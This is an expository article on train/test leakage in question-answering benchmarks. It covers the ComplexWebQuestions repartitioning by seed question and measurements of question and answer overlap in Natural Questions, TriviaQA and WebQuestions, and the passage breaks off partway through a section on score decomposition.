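# Train/test leakage in question-answering benchmarks and how repartitioning reveals it

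## How question-answering benchmarks are built, divided and scored

A question-answering benchmark is a collection of questions with known answers, used to measure how well a computer system answers them. Its makers divide the questions into a training set and a test set, and readers take a system's test score as an estimate of how it would do on new questions. The estimate goes wrong when the two sets have too much in common, because a system can then get test questions right by reproducing patterns from its training. One way to detect this is to divide the same questions differently, train again and compare the scores. The creators of ComplexWebQuestions, a benchmark of multi-step questions, did this in 2018.

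### Items and settings

Every item has a question and at least one accepted answer, but its other contents vary by benchmark. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to write up to five questions about each Wikipedia paragraph they were given. One paragraph explains that precipitation "falls under gravity"; the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the accepted answer is "gravity", copied from the text. At least two more people marked their own answers to the questions used to measure performance, so most of those questions have more than one accepted answer.

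Other benchmarks require the answer in another form. Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2021), in *QA Dataset Explosion*, illustrate the options with the sentence "Einstein was born in 1879". A system may have to copy "1879" from it, choose between 1879 and 1880, answer yes or no to "Was Einstein born in 1880?", or write a free-form answer.

Researchers also distinguish settings by what the system may consult. In *reading comprehension*, it receives the passage that contains the answer. In *open-domain* answering, it receives only the question and has to retrieve evidence from a large collection. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) compare this to an open-book exam. In *closed-book* answering, the system has no collection to consult. It is a language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict words, and it must answer from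 its parameters, the numbers that store what it learned.

The same questions can be used with supporting documents or without them, which is called closed-book. Roberts and colleagues trained a language model called T5 on the questions from three benchmarks, leaving out the documents that come with them. On Natural Questions, which consists of Google queries, their best closed-book model scored 35.2, against 41.5 for the best retrieval system in their comparison. On the smaller WebQuestions, it was slightly ahead, 42.8 to 42.4. In *NanoKnow* (2026), every model tested was more accurate when given a passage containing the answer, though the relative gain was smaller for larger models. Closed-book scores are also harder to interpret, because a right answer can come from the text on which the model first trained or from the benchmark's own training questions, and the score is the same either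 way.

In *visual question answering*, the questions are about an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) describes a dataset of 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs, three per photograph, such as "What is the mustache made of?" Ten people answered each question, and about 89% of the answers are a single word. Systems for this task commonly choose from a fixed list of the answers in the training set. Rogers and colleagues point out that this convention rules out any test question whose answer is not in that set.

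*Knowledge-graph question answering* (KGQA) uses a database of linked facts. Each fact is a triple of subject, predicate and object, for instance a film, the relation "part of the series" and the Star Wars series. Wikidata, the largest open general-purpose graph, holds around 20 billion triples about more than 120 million items, according to *The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset* (2026). *MARS* (2026) defines the task in two steps: the system turns a question and a graph into a query in SPARQL, the standard language for searching such graphs, and running the query yields the set of answers. To list the Star Wars films, the WDQS tutorial's *Basic SPARQL query*, a lesson for users of Wikidata, gives this:

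```
SELECT ?item
WHERE { ?item wdt:P179 wd:Q22092344 . }
```

SELECT names the variable to report. WHERE contains a triple with one part left unknown, and the database returns every value that fits. P179 means "part of the series" and Q22092344 is the identifier for the Star Wars films. Replacing Q22092344 with another identifier changes the series, so one pattern can produce thousands of questions. Each item in ComplexWebQuestions (Talmor and Berant, 2018, *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*) has a question, its answers, a SPARQL query and snippets of web text, so the benchmark can be used both for KGQA and for answering from the web.

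### Scores

*Precision@1* is the share of questions for which the system's highest-scoring answer is correct. Talmor and Berant count an answer as correct if it matches any one of the correct answers, character for character. KGQA papers often call this measure Hit@1, and it is the main accuracy measure in *The Structure-Content Trade-off in Knowledge Graph Retrieval* (2025). When a question has several answers, a system gets full credit for giving any one of them. In ComplexWebQuestions, 70% of questions have just one answer, but the average is 2.3.

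*Exact match* is the percentage of questions on which the answer is identical to an accepted one, usually after some cleanup of the text. Rajpurkar and colleagues, for example, ignore punctuation and articles.

*F1* gives partial credit. For text answers it compares words. Precision $P$ is the share of the system's words that appear in the accepted answer, recall $R$ is the share of the accepted answer's words that the system produced, and

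$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, prefer F1 because of cases like a system answering "Charles III" when the accepted answer is "King Charles III". That answer has $P = 1$ and $R = 2/3$, so its F1 is 0.8, while its exact match score is zero. SQuAD's scoring takes the best F1 across each question's accepted answers, then averages over questions. For KGQA, the formula applies to sets of answers, as in the survey *Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2021). If four films are correct and a system returns three films, two of them correct, then $P = 2/3$, $R = 1/2$ and F1 is about 0.57. Precision@1 would be either 1 or 0, depending on whether the first film returned is correct.

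Matching strings undercounts correct answers, sometimes badly. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers to Natural Questions that exact match had marked wrong and found that only 62% were actually wrong. Of the rest, 20 differed from the accepted answer only in phrasing, another 20 were correct but missing from the list of accepted answers, and 17 belonged to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or the article in question. Human answers also lose marks on SQuAD's test set, where they reach 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1, mostly because of optional words at the edges of answers. To account for disagreement between people, Agrawal and colleagues give an answer $\min(n/3, 1)$ points, where $n$ is the number of people who gave it. *NanoKnow* uses a language model to judge the answers. Because scores depend on the metric, a comparison between two partitions of a benchmark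 has to use the same one for both.

### Random splits and the assumption behind them

A *partition*, or *split*, divides a dataset into training, development and test sets. The system learns from the training set. Its developers use the development set (also called the validation set) to choose between versions of the system, then publish its score on the test set. Roberts and colleagues, for example, set aside 10% of the training questions and kept whichever version of the model did best on them. Choosing by test score would favour versions that got lucky on those particular questions. Agrawal and colleagues guard against this by using several test subsets and keeping the results on one of them, the reserve, secret. If a system scores much better on the standard test questions than on the reserve, the organisers investigate.

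A *random split* assigns each question to a set independently, ignoring where the question came from. *ComQA* (2018), a benchmark of 11,214 questions, has a random 70/10/20 split, and the practice is common enough that papers seldom defend it. The justification is a short piece of statistics. Suppose the items are independent draws from one source $D$, and a system $f$ has learned from the training items alone. Write $s(f,z)$ for its score on item $z$. The $m$ test items are independent of everything that shaped $f$, so

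$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s(f,z_j)\,\middle|\,f\right] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\left[s(f,z)\right].$$

A system's average score on the test set is an unbiased estimate of its expected score on a new question from the same source, and the estimate is precise if there are enough questions. *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge* (2022) lists 3,610 test questions for the open-domain version of Natural Questions. With that many questions, a score near 35% has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points.

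All of this assumes that questions are independent, but benchmark makers rarely collect them one at a time. SQuAD has up to five questions per paragraph, VQA has three per photograph, and a program can generate a dozen from one query. If a random split sends 80% of questions to training, a test question from a batch of $k$ questions with a common origin has a $1 - 0.2^{k-1}$ chance of having at least one other question from its batch in the training set. That is 80% for pairs, 96% for batches of three and 99.8% for batches of five. The test average therefore roughly estimates the score on further questions from batches that training already covers. Questions about new paragraphs may well be harder.

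Rajpurkar and colleagues avoided the problem by randomly dividing articles instead of questions. They put 80% of their 536 articles in the training set and 10% in each of the other two sets, then assigned every question to the same set as its article. This is a *group split*, a partition that keeps all questions with a common origin in the same set.

Some evidence from other language tasks shows how much random splits inflate scores. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, compared scores under random splits with scores on new samples of similar text for seven tasks, and the random-split scores were consistently higher. In one task, detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the system made 80% fewer errors than random guessing under a random split, but only 45% fewer on text from a different collection of books. *What's the Meaning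 of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) attributes the inflated scores to sentences from the same document appearing in both the training and test sets. That probably explains part of the gap, but the new samples also differed in date or publisher, so some of it must be ordinary drift. Søgaard and colleagues also built splits that made training and test data as different as they could, and on four of the seven tasks even those gave higher scores than new data did.

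### Leakage and spurious correlation

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) defines leakage broadly, as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and what it predicts, caused by how people collected, sampled or processed the data. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reports of leakage affecting 329 papers across 17 scientific fields. For benchmark partitions, it is more useful to define *leakage* narrowly, as information in the training set that helps with test questions in a way the benchmark's makers did not mean to reward.

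A *spurious correlation* is a link between features of a question and its answer that holds in the dataset but not in the task the dataset is meant to represent. *A survey of methods for revealing and overcoming weaknesses* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2022) mentions a popular numerical reasoning benchmark in which the most common answer to "How many" questions is 2. A model can earn points on these questions by always answering "2", without reasoning about numbers.

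Discussions of leakage often run together a test item that is present in training, a test item that is related to a training item, and a pattern that runs through the whole dataset. Four invented questions separate them:

| No. | Set | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training | Which architect designed the bridge in Velden? | Ida Roth |
| 2 | Test | Which architect designed the bridge in Velden? | Ida Roth |
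| 3 | Test | Which architect designed the bridge in the town where Karl Munk was born? | Ida Roth |
| 4 | Test | How many arches does the bridge in Norby have? | 2 |

Question 2 appears word for word in the training data, so a system that has stored question 1 can answer it by lookup. Kapoor and Narayanan classify duplicates as a failure to separate training from test data. Random splitting does not prevent this. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting checklist for machine-learning studies, warns that random splitting can spread duplicates across both sets.

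Somebody made question 3 by replacing "Velden" in question 1 with a description, so a search for duplicates would miss it. Answering it properly takes two steps, first finding Munk's birthplace and then the architect of its bridge, but a system that has learned to associate "architect" and "bridge" with Ida Roth can skip the first. Kapoor and Narayanan call this non-independence between training and test samples. Their example is a study that made a claim about new patients but had different tissue images of the same patients in both sets. They count such dependence as leakage unless the claim concerns data with the same dependence. A company whose customers keep asking variants of old questions, for example, might reasonably want a test set full of variants.

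Question 4 resembles no question in the training set. But suppose the benchmark contains thousands of other questions, and most of those that begin "How many" have the answer 2. A system can learn this pattern from the training questions collectively, even if no single one gives the answer away, and the pattern raises its score because it also appears in a random test set. Sen and Saffari cut each test question in Natural Questions down to its first word, and a model trained on full questions still reached an F1 of 50.3, compared with 73.5 normally. The model still had the passage, and "who" or "when" narrows the search a good deal. A crude rule that returned the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when" and so on recovered over 40% of the normal score on four of their five benchmarks.

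Deleting duplicates would fix the problem with question 2 but not the one with question 3. A group split that keeps everything about Velden's bridge in one set fixes both. Neither method fixes the problem with question 4, because "How many" questions come from many different sources and 2 is the usual answer in both the training and test sets. To find out whether a system is merely replying "2", testers need "How many" questions that mostly have other answers.

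## Questions generated from the same source question: ComplexWebQuestions 1.0 and 1.1

ComplexWebQuestions contains 34,689 questions generated from at most 4,737 simpler ones. The two invented questions about the bridge in Velden, one naming the town and the other calling it Karl Munk's birthplace, imitate this process. Version 1.0 randomly distributed the questions generated from each simple question across the training, development and test sets. Version 1.1 keeps them in the same set. One system scored 55.0 on the development set of version 1.0 and 31.1 on that of version 1.1.

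### From a simple question to a complex one

Talmor and Berant took their simple questions from WebQuestionsSP, which pairs each question with a SPARQL query for Freebase, a large knowledge graph. Each of these simple questions is a *seed question*, and complex questions generated from the same seed are *siblings*.

One seed is "What movies have robert pattinson starred in?" Its query returns every film with Pattinson in the cast. A program searches Freebase for another fact that is true of only some of those films, finds that Erwin Stoff produced at least one, and adds the matching triple to the query. Talmor and Berant had written 687 templates, each a phrase with a slot for a name, and the program attaches the right one to the seed, here "and is the movie that was produced by Erwin Stoff". A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, rewords the clumsy result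 as "Which Robert Pattinson film was produced by Erwin Stoff?", and one or two other workers check the rewording. The answers come from running the new query on Freebase. About 200 workers took part, at an average cost of 11 cents a question.

The program has four ways of complicating a query:

| Type | Share of questions | Change to the seed's query | Answers compared with the seed's | Example |
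|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 45% | Replace a named entity with a variable, and add a triple that only that entity fits | The same | "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?" |
| Conjunction | 45% | Add a condition | Fewer | "What films star Taylor Lautner and have costume designs by Nina Proctor?" |
| Superlative | 5% | Sort the answers by some number and keep the top one | One | "Which school that Sir Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date?" |
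| Comparative | 5% | Keep the answers on one side of a numerical threshold | Fewer | "Which of the countries bordering Mexico have an army size of less than 1050?" |

The program applies conjunctions, superlatives and comparatives only to seed questions with at least two answers, and each must remove some of those answers but not all. A composition replaces a name in the seed with a description that fits only the thing named, so the question takes more steps to answer but keeps the same answers.

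That difference affects how much a model can gain from having seen a sibling in training. If the test question is a composition, all of the seed's answers are correct for it, and any sibling's answers belong to the same set. A model that repeats a training sibling's answer is therefore right, since precision@1 requires only one correct answer. The generation rules guarantee this for compositions, which make up 45% of the benchmark. Repeating a sibling's answer is less reliable when the test question is a narrowed one. A composition sibling has a short list of answers that includes every correct one and at least one wrong one, while another narrowed sibling may have the same answer or a different one.

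### The president of Pakistan in 1980

Talmor and Berant (2018), in *Repartitioning of the ComplexWebQuestions Dataset*, a short note that followed the original paper by four months, illustrate the problem with the seed "Who was the president of Pakistan in 1980?" They list three of its descendants, all compositions. One is "The country that contains Balochistan, Pakistan had what President in 1980?" The other two describe Pakistan as the nation that uses the Pakistani rupee and as the country whose capital is Islamabad. With readable names in place of Freebase's identifiers, and a good deal of simplification, the query for the Islamabad question differs from the seed's like this:

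```
Seed:      Pakistan  president_in_1980  ?x .

Complex:   ?y  capital            Islamabad .
           ?y  president_in_1980  ?x .
```

Only Pakistan fits the line about Islamabad, so the answer to both queries is Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq.

If the Balochistan question is in the training set and the Islamabad question is in the test set, a model that has learned to associate Zia-ul-Haq with the wording of the Balochistan question can skip the first step, finding the country, as with the bridge in Velden. Talmor and Berant describe this as a spurious correlation between the terms "1980" and "Pakistan" and the president's name. The Islamabad question does not contain the word "Pakistan", so the cue would have to be "president" together with "1980", or "Pakistan" in the text the search engine returns.

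The systems in the experiment can't answer from memory alone. They copy their answers from web snippets, so a memorized name must also appear in the search results. But the results for such a question usually mention several politicians, and a model that has seen one of them as the right answer to a similar question can easily pick that one.

A search for near-duplicates would miss many of these pairs. Workers earned a bonus for wording their questions very differently from the machine's, and their questions contain 14,282 distinct words, compared with 9,489 in the machine's versions. In a sample of 100 questions, they used a synonym in 54% and added new material in 29%. Hugging Face, which hosts datasets, lists three questions generated from the same seed question about whom the rapper Tupac Shakur dated. One describes Shakur as the artist who recorded a certain song, and another reads "Who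 did the digital underground actor date?" These two have the same answers and almost no words in common. The third uses Shakur's name but narrows the answer to a nominee for a particular acting award.

### How often a random split separates siblings

Talmor and Berant write that siblings end up in both the training and test sets "with high probability". The 34,689 questions came from at most 4,737 seeds, an average of at least 7.3 questions per seed. The average could be higher because the program sampled its seeds and may not have used all of them. If 80% of questions go to the training set, the formula for batches of questions with a common origin gives a test question with six siblings a $1 - 0.2^6$ chance, or 99.99%, of having at least one of them in training. On average, 4.8 of the six are there. If every seed had exactly seven questions, a test set of 3,500 would contain about 0.2 questions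 without a sibling in the training set.

Hugging Face lists 27,734 training, 3,480 development and 3,475 test questions. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on knowledge-graph question answering, lists 27,639, 3,519 and 3,531. Both sets of figures add up to 34,689, so one may describe version 1.0 and the other version 1.1. The training set's actual share is 80.0% by the first count and 79.7% by the second, and the probability stays at 99.99% with either.

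However, seeds vary in size, and a seed that produced only one question cannot leak. Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of the 4,737 seeds produced one question each. Those roughly 2,368 questions would make up 7% of the dataset. The remaining seeds would have more than 13 questions each, so virtually all of their test questions would share a seed with a training question, and about 93% of the test set would still be exposed. The 99.99% figure is therefore too precise, but it is hard to think of plausible seed sizes under which a random split would have left most test questions unexposed.

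### Why the original paper missed the leak

None of this was visible in the first scores on the benchmark because of how the systems worked. *SimpQA* sends the whole question to Google and extracts an answer from the top 100 snippets. *SplitQA* can also break the question in two, using a decomposition network, a small neural network that outputs where to cut. For a composition, it answers the inner part ("the country that has Islamabad as its capital"), inserts the result into the rest and searches again. For a conjunction, it answers both parts separately and keeps the answers they have in common. In both cases, SplitQA then compares its best answer with SimpQA's and returns the one with the higher confidence score.

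Both systems rely on a *reading model* to find answers in the snippets. In the original paper, Talmor and Berant used one that its developers had trained on SQuAD, and they did not train it on ComplexWebQuestions. Its training data therefore contained no siblings of the test questions, so the model could not reproduce a sibling's answer from training.

Other parts of the systems were trained on ComplexWebQuestions but did not pick up the leak. One was a program that ranks candidate answers, using the reading model's score as one of its inputs, which Talmor and Berant retrained on the new dataset. *Evaluating Semantic Parsing against a Simple Web-based Question Answering Model* (Talmor, Geva and Berant, 2017) describes the original version, which was built for a different benchmark and has 892 features. These include how often a candidate appears in the snippets, whether words from the question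 occur near it, and whether the candidate answer to a "who" question is a person's name. Only the 50 most common content words in the dataset have features of their own. A ranker like this can learn that "who" calls for a person, but it has almost no way to store the fact that "Islamabad" and "1980" go with Zia-ul-Haq.

The decomposition network was trained on 24,708 compositions and conjunctions from the benchmark. Training questions generated from the same source question as a test question may well have helped it choose where to split the test question, since they often contain similar phrases. But the network outputs only positions in the question, so it cannot output a memorized answer. SplitQA's original test score of 27.5 was therefore probably fair, despite the faulty partition. This kind of leak inflates scores only for systems that learn from the training answers and have enough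 capacity to memorize them.

### Dividing the seeds

Talmor and Berant discovered the problem when they trained a reading model on ComplexWebQuestions itself and got scores that they considered unreasonably high. They fixed it by dividing the seeds at random, instead of the questions, and putting each question in the same set as its seed. This is a group split, like the division of SQuAD by article. All the questions generated from the Pakistan question are now in one set, and no development or test question shares a seed with a training question.

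TAU NLP, the Tel Aviv University research group that maintains the benchmark, announced version 1.1 on 1 July 2018, with the same questions in the new partition. The dataset records each question's seed in a field called `webqsp_ID`, so it is easy to check that the sets share no seeds, or to divide the seeds again.

For the comparison, Talmor and Berant combined SimpQA and SplitQA with reading models trained in different ways:

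- *Pretrained* is the system from the original paper, whose reading model learned from SQuAD.
- *NoDecomp* uses a reading model called DocumentQA, trained on 24,649 examples from ComplexWebQuestions, each with the snippets for the complete question. The name refers only to this training. SplitQA still cuts up questions before it passes them to a NoDecomp reading model.
- *Decomp* is DocumentQA trained on those examples and on the simpler questions that result from cutting them up, 63,263 examples in all.

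The scores are precision@1 on the development set:

| System | Reading model trained on the benchmark? | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpQA + Pretrained | No | 20.4 | 20.5 | +0.1 |
| SplitQA + Pretrained | No | 29.0 | 27.6 | −1.4 |
| SimpQA + NoDecomp | Yes | 47.8 | 30.6 | −17.2 |
| SplitQA + NoDecomp | Yes | 55.0 | 31.1 | −23.9 |
| SplitQA + Decomp | Yes | not reported | 35.6 | |

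The systems with a Pretrained reading model are controls. They do not learn from the training answers in a way that would let them exploit siblings, so a new partition should barely change their scores unless the new development questions are easier or harder. SimpQA + Pretrained's score changed by 0.1 points, so the new questions are about as hard as the old ones, at least for a system of this kind. The obvious explanation for the 17-point fall in SimpQA + NoDecomp's score is therefore the loss of siblings.

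The table also shows that much of the apparent benefit of training on the benchmark depended on the old partition. Replacing the Pretrained reading model with the NoDecomp one raised SimpQA's score by 27.4 points on version 1.0 but by only 10.1 points on version 1.1, a 63% smaller gain. For SplitQA, the gain shrank by 87%, from 26.0 points to 3.5.

Pretrained and NoDecomp differ in their reading models as well as their training data, so the switch to DocumentQA could have raised or lowered the gains behind these percentages. In the original paper, Talmor and Berant also tested DocumentQA without training it on ComplexWebQuestions, and it scored 18.7 on whole questions and 21.5 with decomposition on the development set of version 1.0. Training added 29.1 and 33.5 points to those scores on version 1.0. Nobody reported the same two starting scores for version 1.1. If they had stayed the same,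 as the control's did, the gains on version 1.1 would be 11.9 points for SimpQA and 9.6 for SplitQA, which means 59% and 71% of the original gains would have vanished. The figure for SimpQA barely changes, but the earlier 87% for SplitQA looks too high, because DocumentQA was a weaker starting point for that system than the reading model it replaced.

### A conclusion about methods that also changed

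The leak raised scores across the board and also exaggerated the benefit of decomposition for reading models trained on the data. The original paper's main claim was that splitting complex questions into simple ones helps a system answer them. With a reading model trained on the data, SplitQA + NoDecomp beat SimpQA + NoDecomp by 7.2 points on version 1.0 but by only 0.5 on version 1.1. With the Pretrained reading model, decomposition added 8.6 points on version 1.0 and 7.1 on version 1.1, so most of the benefit for a model not trained on the data was real.

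Talmor and Berant point out that SplitQA passes simple questions to its reading model, but the NoDecomp model was trained only on complex ones. Adding the simple questions to its training produced SplitQA + Decomp, which scored 35.6 on the development set of version 1.1, 4.5 points more than SplitQA + NoDecomp. Part of that gain may come from having more than twice as many training examples. On version 1.0, siblings seem to have hidden the mismatch between training and use. Half a question, such as "Who was president in 1980?", can be enough to trigger a remembered answer, and SplitQA gets two chances to do so, one with the whole question and one with its parts. This explanation is a guess that Talmor and Berant did not test, but it fits the pattern in the scores.

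Comparisons with human performance would also have been misleading. In the original paper, one or both of the researchers tried 100 development questions using Google, with a limit of four minutes per question, and got 63.0% right. A SplitQA score of 55.0 would have been only eight points lower, while the best development-set score on version 1.1 is more than 27 points below the human score. Because the human score comes from only 100 questions, its standard error is almost five points, so an eight-point gap would have been hard to distinguish from no gap.

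After choosing SplitQA + Decomp on the development set, Talmor and Berant ran it once on the test set of version 1.1. It scored 34.2, the best result on the benchmark at the time. SplitQA + Pretrained scored 25.9 on the same test set.

### How firm the comparison is

The large falls, from 47.8 to 30.6 and from 55.0 to 31.1, are in development scores. Talmor and Berant did not run the NoDecomp systems on either test set. This is a small weakness, since wherever they report both development and test scores for a system, the two differ by at most 1.7 points. On the test set, the SimpQA control fell from 20.8 to 19.9 and the SplitQA control from 27.5 to 25.9. Both falls are slightly larger than on the development set, but much smaller than those of the trained systems.

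A more serious gap is that Talmor and Berant report only one score per system and version. A neural network trained twice on the same data can get different scores, and a second random division of the seeds would have produced a somewhat easier or harder development set. Ordinary sampling error gives a sense of scale. With 3,500 independent questions, a score near 31% has a standard error of 0.8 points. The questions in version 1.1 are not independent, because siblings now share a set and a system that fails on one will often fail on the others. In the worst case, the development set would count as roughly 470 independent questions, one for each seed, and the standard error would be about 2.1 points. A fall of 17 points is still far outside that range, but the SplitQA control's 1.4-point fall and SplitQA's half-point lead over SimpQA are well within it.

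SplitQA + Pretrained is also an imperfect control because, despite its name, its decomposition network was trained on the benchmark. In version 1.0, the network's training set included questions generated from the same source questions as the ones it later had to split. Losing that overlap in version 1.1 could account for some of the 1.4-point drop. Talmor and Berant do not state whether they retrained the network for version 1.1. If they did not, it had already been trained on many of the new development questions, which would have raised the control's score. They base their own argument on SimpQA + Pretrained, which has no decomposition network. Even if the whole 1.4-point drop came from harder questions, more than 22 points of SplitQA + NoDecomp's drop would remain unexplained.

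Repeating the experiment exactly would be difficult because version 1.0 was no longer available by 2022, according to *AutoQGS* (2022), a paper on generating questions from SPARQL queries. But that version's random split has no special importance. Anyone can pool the roughly 31,000 training and development questions of version 1.1, whose answers are public, and divide them several times at random and several times by source question. Training the same reading model on each division would supply the missing repeated runs.

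### The same seeds in another benchmark

In version 1.1, no seed has questions in both the training and test sets of ComplexWebQuestions. But the seeds come from WebQuestionsSP, which has its own training and test sets, and researchers often use the two benchmarks together. Talmor and Berant drew seeds from both of those sets. The seed about Tupac Shakur, for example, has the identifier WebQTrn-1278, which marks it as a WebQuestionsSP training question, and the questions generated from it are in the ComplexWebQuestions test set. A system trained on both benchmarks can therefore learn the seed's answer from WebQuestionsSP and use it on the ComplexWebQuestions test set.

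*Simple Is Effective* (Li, Miao and Li, 2024) found this kind of leakage in the published results of RoG, a system that fine-tunes a language model to predict which relations to follow through a knowledge graph. RoG's developers had trained it on WebQuestionsSP and ComplexWebQuestions together. More than half of the WebQuestionsSP test questions, or variants of them, appear in the ComplexWebQuestions training set, and there is similar overlap in the other direction. When Li and colleagues retrained RoG separately on each benchmark, the share of questions for which its response contained a correct answer fell from 86.7% to 82.2% on WebQuestionsSP and from 61.9% to 60.6% on ComplexWebQuestions.

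The drops are modest compared with those of 2018, and leakage is probably not their only cause. Training on each dataset separately also reduces the amount of training data, especially for WebQuestionsSP, which has only about 3,000 training questions, compared with more than 27,000 in ComplexWebQuestions. The experiment doesn't control for the smaller training sets. One way to do so would be to replace the related questions in the joint training set with the same number of unrelated ones.

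The recorded seeds also make the related questions easy to remove. In *OpCredit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained their question-answering agents on both benchmarks after deleting every training question that shared a source question with any evaluation question. They also removed items that lacked an answer or a starting entity, and together these steps reduced the pool from 30,710 questions to 27,237. Their best agent correctly answered 84.0% of the ComplexWebQuestions test questions, and a competing system, EoG, reached 86.6%. Both systems search Freebase, the graph from which the program generated the questions, so their scores are not comparable with the 34.2 that SplitQA + Decomp achieved with web snippets.

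## Repeated questions and repeated answers in open-domain benchmarks

ComplexWebQuestions has related questions because a program generated them in batches. Benchmarks built from questions people asked independently also have related questions, because different people ask the same things. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined three such benchmarks and found that around 30% of the test questions had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set. More than four-fifths of one closed-book model's score on Natural Questions came from these repeats.

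### Finding the repeats

The three benchmarks are Natural Questions; TriviaQA, whose questions come from trivia websites; and WebQuestions, whose questions come from Google's search suggestions. (The seed questions of ComplexWebQuestions derive from WebQuestions, so some of them may also repeat each other.) All three benchmarks have random splits. None repeats a question word for word, so a search for identical text would have found nothing.

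*Answer overlap* means that a test question's answer is also the answer to some training question. A program can check this, and Lewis and colleagues did so for the full test sets. They normalized all the answers as SQuAD's scoring does and looked for test questions that shared at least one accepted answer with a training question.

*Question overlap* means that the training set contains a paraphrase of the test question with the same answer. Lewis and colleagues didn't trust a program to recognise paraphrases, so they drew 1,000 random test questions from each benchmark and had three expert annotators look for repeats. For each test question, the annotators saw up to 50 training questions whose answers matched the test answer, contained it, or were contained in it. If more than 50 qualified, they saw the 50 that shared the most words with the test question. If none qualified, the test question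 counted as new. Two people annotated 100 questions and agreed 93% of the time.

Choosing candidates by answer finds paraphrases that are worded very differently. One TriviaQA test question asks on which North Sea island St Aidan and St Cuthbert both lived, and its match in the training set asks where Aidan founded a monastery, with a hint that a folk-rock band has the same name as the island. The limit of 50 candidates could still exclude a paraphrase when the answer is very common, so the question-overlap percentages are lower bounds, though probably close ones.

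| Benchmark | Training questions | Test questions | Question overlap | Answer overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79,168 | 3,610 | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| TriviaQA | 78,785 | 11,313 | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| WebQuestions | 3,778 | 2,032 | 27.5% | 57.9% |

TriviaQA's answer overlap is high partly because it lists an average of 13.7 accepted answers per question, compared with 1.2 for Natural Questions and 2.4 for WebQuestions, and each extra alias adds another chance of a match.

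Most of the repeated questions are very close copies. In a sample of 100 pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two, like "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Another 14 required some skill at recognizing paraphrases, and five required more. Each repeated question in Natural Questions had an average of 2.8 duplicates in the training set. A few WebQuestions pairs are only loosely duplicates. One matches a question about where Osama bin Laden was killed with a question about which country he was killed in, but the listed answer to both is Abbottabad, so a model that memorized one would still get credit for the other.

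### Scores on new and repeated questions

Lewis and colleagues used these labels to divide each test set into three groups, or *strata*:

- *Question overlap*: the training set contains a paraphrase with the same answer. A system can succeed by remembering the training question.
- *Answer overlap only*: there is no paraphrase, but the answer also belongs to some other training question. A system can succeed by choosing from the answers it saw in training.
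- *No overlap*: the answer does not appear among the training answers at all.

They then scored seven systems on each stratum. Three search Wikipedia. *DPR* retrieves passages by comparing numerical representations of questions and passages, then copies an answer from one of the passages. *RAG* uses the same kind of retrieval but writes its answer with a language model called BART. *Fusion-in-Decoder* (FiD) also writes its answers and can combine evidence from 100 passages at once. Two other systems are closed-book: an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, and BART on its own, trained to produce answers from questions.

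The last two are *nearest-neighbour* models, which find the training question most similar to the test question and return its answer. One measures similarity with DPR's representations, and the other with TF-IDF, which counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. Both can only return answers from the training set, so their scores show how well a system can do by repetition alone.

These are the exact match scores on Natural Questions:

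| System | Full test set | Question overlap | Answer overlap only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B, closed-book | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, closed-book | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour, DPR | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Nearest neighbour, TF-IDF | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

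BART, trained on 79,168 questions, had almost the same total score as the better nearest-neighbour model, which is an index of those questions. Its pattern of scores across the strata was also almost the same. BART scored lower than the nearest-neighbour model on TriviaQA (26.7 to 28.9) and slightly higher on WebQuestions (27.4 to 26.4). Its no-overlap scores on those two benchmarks were 0.8 and 1.6, respectively.

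*Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) reports the same behaviour. Of BART's 609 correct answers on WebQuestions, 604 were also training answers, and the other five combined words from training answers and the question. Overall, 88.5% of BART's answers were training answers, compared with only 59.3% of the reference answers.

T5-11B, which has a far larger memory, beat every other system on repeated questions, including systems that could look up answers in Wikipedia. On questions with new answers, it scored less than half as high as DPR. The two systems differ by under five points on the full test set but by ten on the no-overlap stratum, so the overall score makes closed-book answering look more competitive than it is on new material. WebQuestions doesn't show this pattern: on its no-overlap stratum, T5-11B scored 22.0, DPR 22.2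 and RAG 21.1.

Across the five trained systems and the benchmarks on which Lewis and colleagues tested them, scores average about 56 points higher on repeated questions than on no-overlap questions. In the version published in 2021, Lewis and colleagues report a mean difference of 61 points between repeated and non-repeated data. That is close to the average with the nearest-neighbour models included, which are bound to score zero on new answers.

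### How much of a total comes from repeats

A system's total score is the average of its scores on the strata, weighted by their size. If stratum $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the test set and the system's accuracy on it is $a_k$, then

$$A = \sum_k w_k a_k,$$

and the share of the system's correct answers that come from stratum $k$ is $w_k a_k / A$.

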